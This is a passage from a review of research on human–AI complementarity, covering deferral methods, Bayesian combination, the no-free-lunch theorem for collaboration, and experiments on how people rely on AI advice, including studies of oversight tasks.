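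An engineer could train the classifier in the ordinary way, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. This works if the classifier is flexible enough and has enough data. Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail otherwise, with an example of two groups of cases and a model too simple to fit both. With invented numbers, suppose an insurer has 60 flood claims, which the handler always gets right, and 40 windscreen claims, at which the handler is poor:

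| How the model learns | Flood claims | Windscreen claims | Model alone | Team, with floods sent to the handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 70% | 70% | 70 of 100 | 60 + 28 = 88 |
| Together with the rejector | 50% | 95% | 68 of 100 | 60 + 38 = 98 |

The handler and the less accurate model make the better team, because that model's limited capacity is concentrated where the handler needs help. A buyer who compared the two models on a standard benchmark would choose the wrong one.

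Training such a system directly to make fewer mistakes is difficult because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, which leaves the training process no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer and replace the count of mistakes with a smooth substitute. Each training case rewards the model for giving probability to the right answer, and also to "defer" if the expert got the case right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this substitute produces the optimal rule above.

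That guarantee does not cover a restricted family of models, where the method may miss a perfect solution even if one exists. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that fixed this problem, but they could not establish whether it kept the original guarantee. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looks for losses with both properties. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to several experts, who may be people or other models and may cost different amounts to use. It covers systems that learn to answer and to defer together (one-stage) and systems that start with a finished predictor and learn only when to defer and to whom (two-stage).

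All these methods end with one partner's answer, whereas Bayesian combination uses both partners' evidence to reach a new one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either multiplies the odds of disease by 70, from 1:999 to 70:999, which is a probability of 6.5%. If both flag the patient independently, the odds rise to 4,900:999, or 83.1%. If the hospital treats patients whose probability is above 50%, one flag would not lead to treatment but two would. The combination can therefore be right when both partners' separate answers are wrong, which a router cannot do.

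The calculation assumes that the doctor and the machine make errors independently. If they always flag the same patients because both rely on the same blood test, the second flag adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%. In 2022 Steyvers and colleagues published a fuller Bayesian model that combines people's confidence with a machine's. They derived conditions under which a person and a machine together beat several people or several machines. Byun and Wilder (2026) point out in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that this analysis assumes that whoever combines the judgements already knows the model's parameters.

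With prediction sets, the machine instead gives the person a short list of answers, and the person has to pick from it. Straitouri and colleagues proposed building the lists by conformal prediction, which starts from past cases with known answers. The engineer records the score the model gave the right answer in each case and finds a cut-off that 95% of those scores exceed. For a new case, the list contains every answer that scores above the cut-off. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, about 95% of lists will include the right answer.

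Suppose a person choosing among 16 diagnoses is right 80% of the time and the machine alone is right 82% of the time. If 95% of the machine's lists contain the right diagnosis and the person picks correctly from 90% of those, the team's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which beats both. The engineer could lower the cut-off so that 99% of lists contain the right diagnosis, but the lists would get longer, and if the person then picked correctly from only 83% of them, accuracy would fall to about 82%. The person cannot get a case right if the list omits the answer, and a list that is too long helps little. The method also helps little with yes-or-no questions, because the machine decides when the list contains one answer and the person decides when it contains both. According to Campagner and colleagues, De Toni and colleagues found that the general problem of achieving complementarity with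 this family of methods is computationally infeasible, so practical systems have to approximate.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that knowing each partner's confidence is not enough to combine their judgements reliably, even when both partners are perfectly calibrated.

In their setting, two or more agents each state a probability that the answer to a question is yes. An agent working alone answers yes if its probability is above 0.5. The theorem uses three definitions:

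- A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the stated probabilities, and nothing else, into a yes or a no.
- A strategy is reliable if, for every possible set of cases on which the agents are calibrated, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent.
- A strategy is non-collaborative if it always gives the same agent's answer whenever every stated probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If that agent states exactly 0.5, the strategy must always break the tie in the same direction.

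The theorem is that every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative, because any rule that really uses both partners will do worse on some set of cases than either partner alone.

The rule "follow whoever is more confident" sounds sensible, but it fails on these 35 cases:

| Cases | Person's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
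| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |

The person states 0.9 in 30 cases, of which 27 have the answer yes, and 0.4 in 5 cases, of which 2 have the answer yes. The person is therefore calibrated, and by symmetry so is the machine. Alone, each gets 30 of the 35 cases right: 27 of the 30 where it answers yes and 3 of the 5 where it answers no. When the two disagree, the one at 0.9 is more confident than the one at 0.4, because 0.9 is further from 0.5. The rule of following the more confident one therefore answers yes in all 6 disagreements and is wrong every time. It is also wrong in the 2 cases where both state 0.4, so it gets only 27 right. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 27 right.

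It would be a mistake to conclude that the rule is simply bad. Here are 15 other cases with the same stated probabilities:

| Cases | Person's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |

Both partners are again calibrated, and each alone gets 12 right. Following the more confident one now gets 14 right. Someone who saw only the person's 0.9 and the machine's 0.4 could not tell which set the case came from, and so could not know the best answer, which is no in one set and yes in the other. Calibration describes how often the person's 0.9 is right overall, but not how often it is right when the machine has given 0.4.

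For any rule that goes against each agent at least once, the proof constructs a set of cases on which the rule fails. The more-confident rule, for example, goes against the machine when the person gives a 0.9 probability of yes and the machine gives 0.4. The construction starts with 3 such cases in which the answer is no. It adds 27 yes cases that the machine recognises with certainty but the person can't tell apart from the first 3. The person gives 0.9 for all 30 and is calibrated. It then adds 2 yes cases that the person recognises with certainty but the machine can't tell apart from the first 3. The machine gives 0.4 for these 2 and the first 3, and is also calibrated.

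The rule gets the first 3 cases wrong, so it scores at most 29 out of 32. The person also scores 29. The machine gets only its 2 confusing cases wrong and scores 30. In a second batch with the roles reversed, the person scores 30 and the machine 29. Over all 64 cases, the person and the machine each get 59 right, and the rule gets at most 58. Peng and colleagues show that the same construction works against any rule of this kind, for any number of agents. They handle ties at 0.5 separately.

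There are two general ways to get around the theorem. One is to combine agents whose errors are independent. If three jurors are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, which is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a machine err independently, especially if they learned from the same textbooks or look at the same scan.

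The more practical solution is to collect data on how the two err jointly. In the 35 cases, the answer is no when the partners disagree and yes when they agree, so a rule based on a record of those cases would get all 35 right. Real records are noisier, but learning to defer relies on this kind of information. Collecting these data takes more work than an ordinary accuracy test, because somebody has to log the person's answer before the person sees the machine's, and then find out the correct answer.

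The theorem also has an exception for an agent that is certain. When a calibrated agent states a probability of exactly 0 or 1, it is always right, whatever the other agent thinks, so following it cannot do harm. One partner can therefore normally decide, while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. For example, a handler could leave windscreen claims to the model except when the policy had expired before the damage occurred. A probability of 0.95 is not enough, because it might be much less reliable when the partners disagree.

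The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show how often sensible rules fail in practice. It applies to right-or-wrong scoring. If the score is instead the squared error of a probability, averaging the two partners' probabilities never does worse than the worse partner. The theorem's strategies also use only the stated probabilities, whereas a handler can reopen the file and look for the reason behind a disagreement. Campagner and colleagues allow for this in their framework by letting the final decision depend on the details of the case.

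### When nobody knows how good the machine is

Joint data are scarce when a model is new or the task is unusual. Byun and Wilder study a person who has to estimate some quantity, such as the effect of a planned experiment. The person can easily ask a machine for its estimate but doesn't know how closely the machine's estimates follow the truth. If they knew, they could use any new information from the machine to improve their own estimate. Because they don't, they need a rule that helps under every possibility they consider plausible.

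Let δ be the weakest link between the machine's estimates and the truth that the person considers possible, measured as a covariance. Let γ be the largest covariance between the two partners' errors that the person considers possible, and let n be the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is error. A rule that is sure to help exists only if

γ < δ × n.

If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative, and any positive δ is enough. Positive correlation makes the condition harder to meet. With δ at 0.5, the condition allows a γ of up to 0.3 for a person whose estimates are 60% error, but only 0.1 for a more accurate person, at 20% error. The guarantee then applies mainly to people who are not very good at the task, which Byun and Wilder interpret as a move towards automation.

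They checked the correlation in two sets of forecasts, using GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. On ForecastBench, which asks about future events, people's errors and the model's had a correlation of 0.96. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, it was 0.22. They then tried prompts meant to make the model think differently from people. The correlation became negative only when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments, which brought it to −0.34.

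That prompt raised the mean squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but lowered the error of the combined forecasts from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The people's forecasts alone, after statistical adjustment, had an error of 0.0052. The gain is small, and newer models may err differently, but in this case a less accurate model was more useful when combined with people.

### Good enough to help before it is good enough to replace

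As a machine improves, it should become a better assistant, but the person it assists also finds it harder to outperform the machine alone. Amin and colleagues model both effects. In their model, the person and the machine each draw on a common pool of clues about an unknown quantity, and more clues make an estimate more precise. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has.

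If people correctly allowed for the overlap between their evidence and the machine's, the machine's advice would never make their judgments worse, and the machine alone would never be the best choice. Both can happen because of correlation neglect, the habit of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. A doctor who has seen a blood test, and then treats a machine's reading of the same test as independent evidence, would put the patient's probability of disease at 83% when it was 6.5%.

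In a simple case, the person's precision and that of the background knowledge available to everyone are both 1, and the machine's precision is m. The average squared errors are then

- person alone: 1/2
- machine alone: 1/(1 + m)
- person with machine: 1/(2 + m) + 2λm/(2 + m)².

The last term is the penalty for overlap. It disappears if the partners share no clues. Comparing the three errors gives two thresholds. If the overlap is more than half, the machine starts to help the person only when m exceeds 2(2λ − 1). With less overlap than that, even a weak machine helps. The machine alone beats the assisted person when m exceeds

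[1 − 2λ + √((1 − 2λ)² + 16λ)] / 4λ.

Complementarity is possible only between the two:

| Share of the machine's clues that the person already has | Machine helps above a precision of | Machine is better alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 60% overlap, a weak machine with a precision of 0.2 raises the person's error from 0.500 to 0.504. A machine as precise as the person lowers it to 0.467, which is better than either achieves alone. At a machine precision of 1.5, the assisted person's error falls further, to 0.433, but the machine alone has an error of 0.400. At 75% overlap, working together is never the best choice. As the machine's precision rises, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the machine alone.

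Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if machines keep improving and people's use of them does not. The second condition matters a great deal, since the upper threshold exists only because the people in the model never learn to discount evidence they have already counted. The model also holds the overlap steady as the machine improves. This is reasonable while the machine draws on the same pool of sources, but a new sensor or a change in what the person looks at could alter the overlap. Researchers still need to measure the overlap in real work.

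The practical advice is more reliable. Amin and colleagues suggest training machines to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that reduce double counting. For example, a medical system could mark which parts of its recommendation are based on results the doctor has already read. Byun and Wilder likewise want developers to train and test models for the new information they give people, as well as for accuracy.

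### Objections to complementarity as a measure

Some philosophers doubt that complementarity is the right thing to aim for. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise four objections to using it as a measure by itself:

1. It lacks a clear theoretical basis. Existing accounts describe how people and machines differ, but not how a team turns two judgements into one.
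2. It is available only afterwards. Somebody has to know the right answers to calculate it, so it cannot tell a doctor whether to trust the machine about the patient in the room.
3. It is relative, and considers only accuracy. A person who is right 55% of the time and a machine that is right 58% of the time achieve complementarity by reaching 61% together, which may be useless. A good average can also hide worse results for one group of patients.
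4. It ignores the size of the gain and what the gain costs in time, attention and training.

They reply by claiming less for complementarity. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A patient or regulator deciding whether to accept a team's diagnosis needs evidence that the team's process is reliable. A record of complementarity is part of that evidence, along with proper validation, results for separate groups, training, and monitoring after updates. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because a person who simply deferred to a machine that is always right would be part of a reliable process without improving on the machine. It isn't sufficient either, for the reasons given in the third objection.

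This reply mostly accepts the objections, and seems right to. The fourth is the easiest to meet within the original definition, because the loss can include the cost of the person's time. If a handler reviews 100 claims at $12 each and prevents one more $400 mistake than the model alone would, the pair is more accurate than either partner. But the insurer has spent $1,200 to save $400, so a loss measured in dollars would show no complementarity. The second objection has no such remedy. A hospital can use past results to choose an arrangement, but the doctor still has to judge whether the machine is wrong in each new disagreement.

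## Laboratory experiments on decisions made with machine advice

In a typical laboratory experiment on machine advice, people answer questions both on their own and with a machine's suggestion on the screen. The researchers know the right answers, so they can compare people's scores with and without the suggestion to the machine's own score. On average, people do better with the machine than without it, but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever is better.

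### The average of 106 experiments

The best-known evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people and the machine each did alone and how well they did together, along with the number of participants and the spread of their scores. Of the 5,126 papers the search found, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons, because many experiments tested several versions of the machine or the screen.

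The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread in scores:

g = (average with the machine − average of the baseline) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. In the earlier insurance example, the scores were 80 for the handler alone, 86 with the model and 90 for the model alone. If those were averages for many handlers, with a standard deviation of 10 claims, the gain from the model would be a g of 0.6 and the shortfall against it a g of −0.4. The real averages have the same pattern:

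| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

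Augmentation was common, but complementarity was common only where people outperformed the machine on their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. It may also matter that in more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's input. A person who is better than the machine can improve on their own results by accepting a few good corrections, but a person who is worse has to give up their own answer in most disagreements to do better than the machine, and people rarely do that.

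The evidence for a gain on creative tasks is weak. It comes from 34 comparisons, and the gain could be zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Creative work possibly divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each did the whole task, and any disagreements then had to be settled. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

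The results also varied greatly. About 98% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result for any particular product. The average gain over people alone is probably somewhat too high, because the pattern of results suggests that journals were more likely to publish large gains. The comparison with the better partner showed no sign of this bias.

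### Hotel reviews and birds

One of the included papers, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), shows how much the task matters. Participants decided whether hotel reviews were fake, or identified birds or satellite images from a short list of categories. They saw each item with the machine's answer and, in some cases, a note on how accurate the machine was on items of that type. The researchers kept the screen, the pool of participants and the machine's accuracy the same across tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues give the results for two of them:

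| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, participants scored 18 points below the machine when working alone and 4 points below it when they had its help, so they would still have done better to accept all of its answers. On birds, participants with the machine's help did better than either participants or the machine alone.

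If half of the reviews are fake, a coin toss gets 50%, so people who score 55% can barely tell real reviews from fake ones and have little basis for overruling the machine. The bird task had ten species, so a score of 81% shows knowledge of birds, and someone who knows what a cardinal looks like can easily reject a wrong label. If the person's and the machine's mistakes were independent, choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would give 88% on reviews and 95% on birds. Participants fell 19 points short of that on reviews but only 5 points short on birds.

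### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the 106 experiments used simple classifiers, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn that the averages may not hold for current systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). AI agents find and screen the papers and extract the numbers, and they run again on a schedule as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

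The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Those who did may have studied unusual tasks. The agents can also misread a paper, and the human checks covered just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two results agree closely despite coming from different studies and different kinds of AI, so the shortfall is less likely to be specific to older classifiers. The new analysis also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the earlier suggestion but is only a correlation across studies.

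A smaller meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), pooled 21 comparisons with 2,798 participants and found that the ideas of people using generative AI were somewhat more creative than those of people working alone (g = 0.27). This is evidence of augmentation only, because it doesn't show whether people using AI did better than AI alone.

### Harder questions and stronger models

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether routing questions between people and a stronger model, or giving people better help, could improve on the model alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required reading a long text, some covered graduate-level science, and some required judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. More than 420 online participants answered without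 help from the researchers' model, GPT-5-mini. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its choice.

The researchers dropped one source because the model got 98% of it right, used part of the rest to set the routing thresholds, and tested the result on 952 questions. The model scored 68.9%, the participants' majority answer 49.9%, and the best routing method 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from luck. On 8.9% of questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so perfect routing could have gained almost nine points. But the router had to rely on confidence, and the model was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the suspicious transcripts, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

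Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions of this kind, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Nearly all of the clear improvement came where the model's own answer was already right:

| | People alone | People shown two answers |
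|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. Participants showed limited ability to tell right advice from wrong, taking the model's advice 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

In a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. To give people a better chance, they chose sources that left room for both humans and AI to contribute. Committees of three people scored 62.5%, close to the 65.3% scored by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. The committee was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, so using the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

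Although the humans and models were evenly matched and made different mistakes, routing between them did not, on average, beat the better partner alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better partner alone.

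The follow-up also tested assistance. In one version, people saw Sonnet's three top answers in random order, with reasons but without its confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but this average hides two large changes:

- On the 34.7% of questions that Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which cost 5.6 points overall.
- On the 65.3% that Sonnet got right, committee accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which added 4.8 points overall.

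The gain matters little to a team that can already use Sonnet's answers, because it comes on questions that Sonnet gets right anyway. The loss is serious because it comes on the questions Sonnet gets wrong, which are the ones the team needs people for. Listing alternatives did not solve this. On two of the datasets, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time.

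Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the assistance caused the changes. The assistant also lacked the web search that the benchmarked model had on two datasets. But results followed a similar pattern with a second form of help, in which a Gemini model split each question into smaller ones. This method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one dataset the model had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

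One result does favour keeping people involved. People's mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes than the mistakes of the two models, Sonnet and Gemini, overlapped with each other. Adding a person could therefore improve results more than adding the other model, provided that somebody could tell when to believe the person.

### Two experiments that found complementarity

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a classroom play a stock-ordering game based on real fashion sales. In each period, the player chose how many units of a product to order. Ordering too few lost sales, and ordering too many left stock that cost money to hold. In one game, some orders never arrived. A standard ordering formula made a recommendation, and in some versions a language model considered the formula's advice and made its own. The score is profit as a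 share of an ideal in which the shop meets all demand and never has stock left over:

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, using the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, using advice from both and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |

The person with advice from both the formula and the language model did about 10% better than the best alternative without that collaboration. The "person alone" in this comparison already had the formula's help, so the experiment measured what the language model added to an ordinary planner's tools and did not test unaided people.

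An average gain like this could arise without anyone beating both their own unaided play and the model's, if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues ruled this out by proving a lower bound on the share of players who beat both. For example, if 70% of players would score 0.5 or less with the better of their own play and the model's, but only 30% of assisted players do, then at least 40% must have beaten both. The same reasoning works for any score. Using the score with the largest gap, they estimated that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of players beat both in the three games, although the estimates are rough because there were so few players.

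Three features of the task plausibly explain why people helped here, though nobody has yet varied them one at a time. First, the players had evidence about when the model was wrong. They could see when an order had not arrived, and they ordered more if the model had not accounted for the missing stock. They also ordered fewer blazers than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. Second, they saw the results every period and could learn from them. Third, an order is a number, so a player who half-trusted the model could order somewhat more or less than it advised, whereas a person answering a multiple-choice question has to pick one answer.

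The game also nearly provides the comparison missing from Lin's examples, because the same people used the same model in different arrangements. Players did better when they made each decision with the model's advice than when the model decided and they offered occasional guidance. A better way of turning their guidance into orders might reduce this difference.

People may also contribute by conversing with the model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. Working alone, people averaged 55.5%, GPT-4o scored 71% and a Llama model scored 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and working with Llama raised it by 16. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o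 alone, and people improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself.

In a conversation, a user can question a step, supply a missing fact or ask the model to try again. Users who were better at working out what information the model had benefited more from it, though they were no better at answering questions alone. But both models are now old, and a stronger model leaves fewer mistakes to fix. Some of the gain may come from letting the model try several times, which a program could do without a person.

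### What changes people's reliance on advice

An intervention can change how often people accept advice, or how well they choose when to accept it. Only choosing better can make the pair score higher than the better of the two would alone. If the insurance handler accepted the model's answer in a random half of the cases where they disagreed, the pair would score 85, halfway between the handler's score and the model's. Accepting more answers at random would bring the pair's score closer to the model's but never above it.

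In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI's advice is wrong. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, using AI recommendations with or without explanations. The recommendations improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the data and found that people with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

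The meta-analyses seem to conflict on whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people improved more on their solo performance when the AI gave explanations. Both findings could be true. If explanations only make people accept more advice, people will do better whenever the AI is better than they are, even if they become no better at spotting its mistakes.

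**Answering first** makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two related designs, which they call cognitive forcing, with 199 participants. People had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer to appear, or ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most, so a company that chooses an interface by customer satisfaction may well remove the safeguard. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought.

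**Easier checking** gives people more reason to check the AI's answers. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. They varied how hard the maze was, how easy the explanation was to check and how much a right answer paid. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking substantially easier than solving the maze from scratch. Higher pay also reduced it. People who accept wrong answers may therefore be making a reasonable decision to save effort.

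Xu and colleagues saw something similar in their data. A suggested answer helped when it directed people to the part of a long passage where they could confirm it. On tedious problems, people tended to use the suggestion to avoid doing the work. A link to the exact policy clause is therefore likely to help an insurance handler more than a fluent paragraph about why the claim is valid.

**Informative confidence** helps people decide which answers to check. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguished this from calibration. An assistant that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Informativeness is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, from 50% for useless confidence to 100% for perfect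 separation.

They showed 110 participants three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. Participants answered, saw an assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. Each worked with one of five simulated assistants for 100 rounds:

| Assistant's accuracy | Separation of right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
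| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The last assistant was no more accurate than the people it advised, yet it helped them as much as any other. Its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, so a person could follow it when it was confident and ignore it otherwise. The assistant was right on 55% of questions. If people got 57% right on the rest, the ideal result would be 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 81%, and they came within three points of it. This helps explain the failures in routing, since people can use confidence well when it is informative, but the models' confidence often wasn't informative enough. Real models are unlikely to reach 99% separation on hard questions.

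Seeing a machine make a mistake can lead people to rely on it too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper of that name. In one task, participants forecast how well business students would do, using information from their applications. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the actual results. Everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. In a follow-up, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

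This is compatible with automation bias, because a person can accept a wrong answer that looks plausible and then stop using the machine after learning of the error. In both cases the person judges the machine by something other than its record on similar questions.

### From paid participants to experts

Short tasks are good for finding causes. Li and Steyvers could hold the assistant's accuracy at 66% and change only its confidence, which no hospital could do with real patients. They also knew the right answer every time, whereas an employer often finds out late or never. If a design fails to help people reject wrong advice under these conditions, there is little reason to assume it will work in an office.

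The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Xu and colleagues' participants answered about 18 questions each in just under an hour, for £15 an hour. They had no special training in the subjects, so they had little chance of correcting the model on graduate-level science. Experts know more, and may have information that is not on the screen, such as how a patient looked on entering the room. People did best in the experiments where they were better than the machine to begin with, so lay participants may understate what experts can add. The 2026 meta-analysis found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants.

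But studies of doctors given wrong advice have found that expertise does not remove the problem of reliance. Margondai and colleagues also describe an experiment in which professional recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than those with a deliberately imperfect one. This result would be hard to predict from an experiment whose participants have not yet formed habits with the machine.

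The machines in laboratory experiments also make mistakes unusually often, because researchers need enough mistakes to study. Li and Steyvers' assistants were wrong on at least a third of questions, and Shi and colleagues rejected datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more. A claims handler may see one bad recommendation in a hundred and go weeks without learning whether a decision was right. The inventory players saw their results every period, an advantage few reviewers have at work.

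Finally, most of these experiments count every mistake equally, so they can miss a benefit like the one in the insurance example, where the pair made more mistakes than the model alone, but each typically cost less. Rare mistakes that would kill someone or lose a million dollars are even harder to study, because an hour of multiple-choice questions contains too few such cases.

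## Choosing and editing machine output in translation, writing and code

In much work with AI, several versions of the result might be good enough. A translator, customer-support agent or programmer gets text from a machine and has to make it usable. They may accept or ignore short suggestions, such as the rest of a line of code, or they may correct a complete draft, which translators call post-editing.

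### When a bad draft costs more than none

A draft saves typing, but the person has to read it, judge it and fix it. These are invented times, in seconds, for translating one sentence:

| | No draft | Good draft | Bad draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Judge | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Write or fix | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 75 |

A good draft saves a translator 30 seconds and a bad one wastes 15, so drafts save time on average if more than a third of them are good. Most of the wasted time is spent persisting with a bad draft. A translator who could recognise and delete one within 5 seconds would lose at most 5 seconds instead of 15.

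Errors that the translator misses can take far more time. If four in five drafts are good, the translator saves an average of 21 seconds a sentence. A wrong dosage in a medical leaflet that takes 20 minutes to trace and correct after delivery would cancel out the time saved on 57 sentences.

Short suggestions take less effort to reject than whole drafts, but they appear constantly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that 21 programmers using Copilot, which suggests code as they type, spent about a third of their time double-checking and editing its suggestions. They checked some suggestions only after accepting them, so a high acceptance rate does not show that the suggestions were right.

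How long it takes to judge output also depends on what the person already knows. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) distinguished two ways programmers use Copilot. When accelerating, they know what to write next and only have to check that the suggestion matches. When exploring, they aren't sure how to proceed and look through suggestions for an approach, which takes more thought. Professionals who knew the programming language best spent more of their time accelerating.

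### Post-editing a translation

Post-editing began to replace translation from scratch in the 2000s and became standard for many kinds of text in the 2010s, according to Machine Translate's *Post-editing (human translation)*. Clients may ask for light post-editing, which only makes the meaning clear.

In experiments from 1989 and 1990, Hans Krings found that post-editing took 7% less time than unaided translation on paper but 20% more on a computer screen. His translators had to think aloud as they worked, which slowed them by nearly a third. Companies later reported large time savings, but at one, Tilde, the edited translations had more errors.

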